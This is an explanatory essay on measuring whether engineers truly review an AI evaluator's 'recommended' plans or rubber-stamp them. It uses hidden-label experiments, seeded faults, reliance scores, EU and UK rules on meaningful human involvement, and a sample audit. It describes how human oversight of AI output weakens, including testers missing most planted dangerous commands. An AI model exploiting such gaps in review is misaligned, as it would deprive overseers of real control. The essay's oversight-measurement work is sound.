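A company that relies on engineers to check an evaluator needs to know whether they still do. It will most likely have the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the engineer took the marked plan, but that rate alone can't show whether engineers are checking. A rate of 80% could mean that engineers read the plans carefully and usually agreed with good advice, or that four in five clicked on the label without reading anything.

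To tell these cases apart, the company has to know how often engineers would choose the same plans without the label. If they would do so 70% of the time, the label accounts for 10 of the 80 percentage points. If the figure is 20%, the label accounts for 60 points, or three quarters of the approvals. The approval log would look the same in both cases, so collecting more approvals wouldn't help.

Researchers often report figures that also fail to show whether people were right to follow an AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their first answer after seeing its advice.

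### Measuring the mark effect

The most direct way to measure the mark effect is to assign the label at random. Someone first removes any plan that would be unacceptable to run. For each migration, a random draw then puts the label on one of the remaining plans or on none, and a separate draw sets their order. The text of the plans stays the same. The company then compares how often engineers choose a plan with and without the label.

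Assigning the label at random makes the agreement rate informative, because the labeled plan is on average no better than the others. With three acceptable plans, engineers who ignored the label would choose the labeled one a third of the time. Suppose they choose it 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A plan gains about 47 points from having the label (80 − 33) and loses about 23 points when another plan has it (33 − 10). The difference between those two cases is 70 points, but the 47-point gain is the relevant figure for a designer deciding whether to use a label at all.

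A random "recommended" label is deceptive, because no evaluator preferred that plan. The company could warn its engineers that some labels will be random, but they would then probably trust every label less, and the experiment would measure the effect of a label they doubt. Random labels are also unsafe if the plans differ greatly in quality, if nobody can reverse them, or if a poor choice could harm people who never agreed to the test. A hospital shouldn't recommend treatments to its patients at random. The researchers who randomized a physician's advice about a torn knee ligament avoided this problem by asking people to imagine the injury.

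Assigning the "recommended" label at random is safer when the evaluator rates the plans about equal. But engineers have the least reason to resist a label when the plans are equally good, so the result wouldn't show how they respond when the labeled plan is worse. The company can test that on old migrations or copies of a database.

For live decisions, the simplest substitute is to hide the label in a random share of cases. The evaluator still picks a plan every time, but the engineer sees no label in, say, one migration out of five. The mark effect is the share of engineers who take the evaluator's pick when they can see the label minus the share who take it when they can't. Nobody sees a false recommendation, but some engineers miss good advice. In the earlier example of selective marking, the label raised the share of good choices from 60% to 68%, so hiding it a fifth of the time would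 lower the overall figure by 1.6 points.

A small effect from the label takes many decisions to detect. To distinguish 80% from 70% reliably, the company needs about 290 migrations with the label and 290 without. Distinguishing 80% from 20% would take only about ten of each.

Hiding the label can also understate its influence if engineers keep choosing the kind of plan that used to carry it, as some of the Memphis hospital's staff may have done with the old opioid default. Asking engineers to choose before they see the label can understate it too, because the label influences them less once they have committed to a plan.

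### How bad a marked plan can be and still win

As with the hospital defaults, the mark effect in percentage points depends on how popular a plan already was. The logit model, which economists use to predict how people divide among options, avoids this problem by giving each plan a score. A plan's share of choices is e (about 2.72) raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the plans. If plan A scores one point more than plan B, people are about 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B.

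Suppose the engineer sees *N* plans. The mark adds λ points to the plan that carries it. Apart from the mark, that plan is worse than its rivals by Δ points, and the rivals are equally good. The marked plan's share is then

e^(λ−Δ) / (e^(λ−Δ) + *N* − 1)

Suppose there are four plans, and the marked one is 2 points worse than each of the others. If the mark has no effect (λ = 0), the share of people who choose the marked plan is e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + 3), or about 4%. If the mark is worth 4 points, the share is e² / (e² + 3), or about 71%. The plans' contents are the same in both cases, so the mark alone turns a plan that few people would choose into the one most people choose.

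| Value of the mark (λ) | Marked plan as good as its rivals | Worse by 2 points | Worse by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 71% | 25% |
| 6 | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 95% |

λ is how much worse the marked plan can be than each rival and still attract as many engineers. In the table, the marked plan gets its fair share of 25% wherever λ equals Δ.

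De facto single-plan approval is therefore a matter of degree. At λ = 8, engineers choose the marked plan at least 95% of the time whether it is as good as the others or 4 points worse, so differences of that size hardly affect the outcome. At λ = 2, the label helps, but engineers still reject most marked plans that are clearly worse. A company has to compare λ with the differences that occur among its plans. If the plans never differ by more than half a point, a mark worth 2 points could decide nearly every choice, but it could do little harm.

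The company can estimate λ from the experiment with hidden marks. The odds of choosing a plan are the share of people who choose it divided by the share who don't, and λ is the natural logarithm of the odds with the mark minus the natural logarithm of the odds without it. If 80% choose the evaluator's pick with the mark and 70% choose it without, the mark raises the odds from 2.33 to 4, and λ is about 0.5. If 80% choose it with the mark and only 20% without, the odds rise from 0.25 to 4, and λ is about 2.8.

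In the logit model, the label influences everyone by the same amount, and a labelled plan's share of choices falls towards zero as the plan gets worse. But some engineers may take the labelled plan whatever it contains. If 30% do, even a disastrous plan will get at least 30% of choices when it has the label. An experiment that labels only reasonable plans can't reveal such a group, so the company also has to find out what engineers do when a bad plan is labelled.

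### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a mistake that the company deliberately puts into a plan, such as a missing backup step, to see whether the approver notices. Similarly, airport security software adds fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and afterwards shows the screeners which ones were fictional. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts, its hired testers stopped only 13.6% of them. The system has to block a seeded plan from running even if the engineer approves it.

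Seeded faults can also help estimate how many real ones engineers miss. Suppose engineers catch 12 of 20 seeded faults, or 60%, and report 30 real faults over the same period. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, there were about 50 real faults (30 / 0.6), and the engineers missed about 20. The estimate is too low if the real faults are subtler, which is likely when the person planting faults chooses ones that are easy to describe. An AI may also make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

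Engineers who reject every plan would catch every planted fault, so the company also has to count how many sound plans they reject. With both counts, it can separate how well engineers tell faulty plans from sound ones (sensitivity, or d′) from how readily they reject plans in general (criterion, or *c*). The test can also change the behavior it measures. If one plan in five contains a planted fault, engineers will look harder than they would if faults were rare. Planting very few faults avoids this, but then the company needs a long time to collect enough results.

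### Logs, times and stated reasons

The plan generator can record which plans the engineer opens. If she never opened B or C, only their titles could have influenced her, which is good evidence that she approved a single plan. Opening them is much weaker evidence that she compared them, because she may have glanced at each for a second. Logs of the airline pilots who looked at several routes and then returned to the computer's poor one would have looked like records of a careful comparison.

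People who check the most may be those who already had doubts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice reported relying on the advice less, and one said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Those who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more. If engineers open plan B because they already distrust the label, making everyone open it may not make the others as critical.

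A questionnaire can't replace watching what people do. In the same research, people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but participants' answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Decision time is most informative when it is short. Three plans of 800 words each take nearly ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an engineer who approves one in 20 seconds hasn't read them all, unless she saw them earlier. A long decision time is weak evidence that she read them, because she may have been doing something else. Benk and Miller also found with their word puzzles that thinking longer doesn't guarantee a better decision.

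An override rate, such as the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject, doesn't show whether people reject the right plans. It becomes a worse measure if managers turn it into a target, because an engineer who has to overrule the evaluator in 10% of cases can just reject every tenth plan.

Written reasons give the company something to examine, but an engineer can copy the evaluator's reasons or look for her own after she has clicked. The company would do better to ask for something that isn't in the marked plan, such as the main advantage of a rejected plan or a fact about the shop that affected her choice. It can also ask for reasons when it hides the label. If engineers mention the evening promotion when the label is hidden but rarely when it is visible, the label is probably keeping them from considering it.

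### Scores for appropriate reliance

None of these measures combines what the person would have done alone with whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of scores that does. The person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The scores then use only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

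relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to correct advice / cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept a correct answer / cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong

The main way to improve on an agreement rate is to leave out the cases in which the engineer and the evaluator already agreed. If an engineer would have chosen plan A anyway, we can't tell from her choice whether she relies on the evaluator.

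Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores on 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Some people saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw which words had influenced it. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which could be chance.

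People without explanations seem to have hardly distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. They switched to correct advice 30% of the time. With only two possible answers, their self-reliance score of 72% means that they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. The researchers take the 72% as a sign that these people could recognize wrong advice to a high degree, but someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would get nearly the same scores. People with explanations did a little better, switching to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time.

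Adding the two scores is therefore a useful check. A person who switches at a fixed rate without considering the advice gets a total of 100%, whatever the rate. In the hotel experiment, the total was 101% without explanations and 108% with them.

Reporting only one score can make a design look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on features, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A combined score can also mislead, because people can raise it by following more advice, provided that most of it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points but had no clear effect on how often people rejected wrong advice (40.0%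 without explanations and 37.7% with them). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates relying on the AI too much or too little from failing to tell when to rely on it. Suppose two engineers each disagree with the evaluator about 100 migrations. In both sets, the evaluator is right 60 times and the engineer 40 times, and an ideal reader of the plans could tell which. The first engineer always accepts the evaluator's choice and makes 60 good choices. Her losses come from relying on the evaluator too much. The second accepts its choice 60 times, the ideal number, but at random. She makes 52 good choices on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), and her losses come from not knowing when the evaluator is right. Telling her to overrule it more often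 would make her results worse.

Guo and colleagues also measure losses by how much harm each mistake does, so choosing a plan that loses a day's orders counts for far more than choosing plan A when plan B was slightly better.

All these scores are harder to apply to plans than to hotel reviews. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly used them for tasks with known right and wrong answers, where the person either accepts or rejects the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices. A migration plan has no answer key, and the engineer can edit it. A company would need experts to rate the plans without seeing the label. It would also have to record the engineer's first choice, and recording it changes the decision the company wants to study.

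### Legal tests of human involvement

Courts and regulators also have to tell a choice from a rubber stamp when a person signs off on what a computer proposes. Their rules mostly concern decisions about people, so they wouldn't normally cover a database migration. They could cover a bank that showed a loan officer three possible decisions with one marked as recommended.

The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on December 7, 2023. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely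 on automated processing".

The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a loophole. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. By the same reasoning, the company that sets a mark could be making the decision even though somebody else clicks.

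Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. That description is close to an agreement rate. If the scores were accurate, a careful bank that examined every application would also refuse most people with low scores. Giving loan officers the same applications with and without the score, a variant of the mark-effect experiment, would provide better evidence.

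Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. Companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must design them so that human overseers can stay aware of this bias and can disregard or override the system's output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

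Awareness of a bias is a modest requirement, because people can accept that the bias exists and still doubt that it affects them, as students in the status quo experiments did. A company could train its staff about automation bias and give them an override button, and still have a λ of 8.

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. On February 5, 2026, it replaced Article 22 with rules that, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, turn a general ban with narrow exceptions into permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The country's data protection regulator, the ICO, explained that phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should

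- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO adds that involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and must come before the decision takes effect. On that view, a plan that runs because a timer expired has had no human involvement. Companies should also record how the person took part. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, since the decisions nobody checks remain automated. A sample audit can therefore show whether reviewers are doing their job, but it can't replace reviewing each case. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* also distinguishes involvement from letting people ask for a human review afterwards, which is a safeguard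 for automated decisions.

Most of the ICO's criteria describe what the reviewer can do. The engineer could have the authority, training and time to reject plan A and still click on it out of habit. Only the requirements that the review be effective and that she consider the relevant data concern what she does, and those are the ones that hidden marks and seeded faults can test.

The guidance isn't final. Its consultation closed on May 29, 2026 (Slaughter and May, *New ICO guidance on ADM*), and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated November 13, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked companies for evidence about AI agents to inform that code, including how they log what agents do.

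### An audit of 300 approvals

Suppose a company audits 300 migration decisions, each with three plans and a "none of these" option. It tells the engineers beforehand that it will hide some labels and plant some faults, and it blocks the faulty plans from running. It then randomly assigns the decisions to three groups.

| What the engineer saw | Decisions | Took the evaluator's pick |
|---|---|---|
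| Label on the evaluator's pick | 180 | 144 (80%) |
| Same kind of pick, label hidden | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| Label on the pick, with its backup step removed | 30 | 18 (60%) |

The mark effect is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 42. The label therefore accounts for about 54 of the 144 approvals in the first group. Engineers would probably have chosen the other 90 plans anyway, so not every approval was a rubber stamp.

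The label's largest effect is evidently to reduce how much engineers read. According to the reading logs, they opened at least one plan besides the marked one in 108 of 180 decisions (60%) when the label was visible, and opened more than one plan in 76 of 90 decisions (84%) when the company hid it. In the other 72 labeled decisions, they took the marked plan 70 times, so about 40% of the labeled decisions were close to single-plan approval.

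Experts who hadn't seen the labels then rated all the plans. Engineers had chosen the plan rated best in 126 of the 180 labeled decisions (70%) and in 54 of the 90 unlabeled ones (60%). The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign in the audit that the label makes ordinary choices worse.

The results for the seeded faults are more worrying, because the missing backup changed only about a quarter of the decisions it could have changed. Engineers avoided the faulty plan in 12 of 30 cases (40%), but they pass over the marked plan 20% of the time even when nothing is wrong with it. They would therefore have avoided it in about six cases anyway, so the fault changed only about six of the other 24 decisions.

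The logit model measures the effects of the label and the backup on the same log-odds scale. The label raised the odds of choosing the evaluator's pick from 1 to 4, so λ is about 1.4. Removing the backup lowered the odds from 4 to 1.5, a drop of about 1 in log-odds. The estimate for the backup is very uncertain because there were only 30 seeded plans, but on these estimates the engineers gave more weight to the word "recommended" than to whether the plan had a backup. With the label, 60% of them chose the faulty plan, while the model predicts that about 27% would have chosen it without the label.
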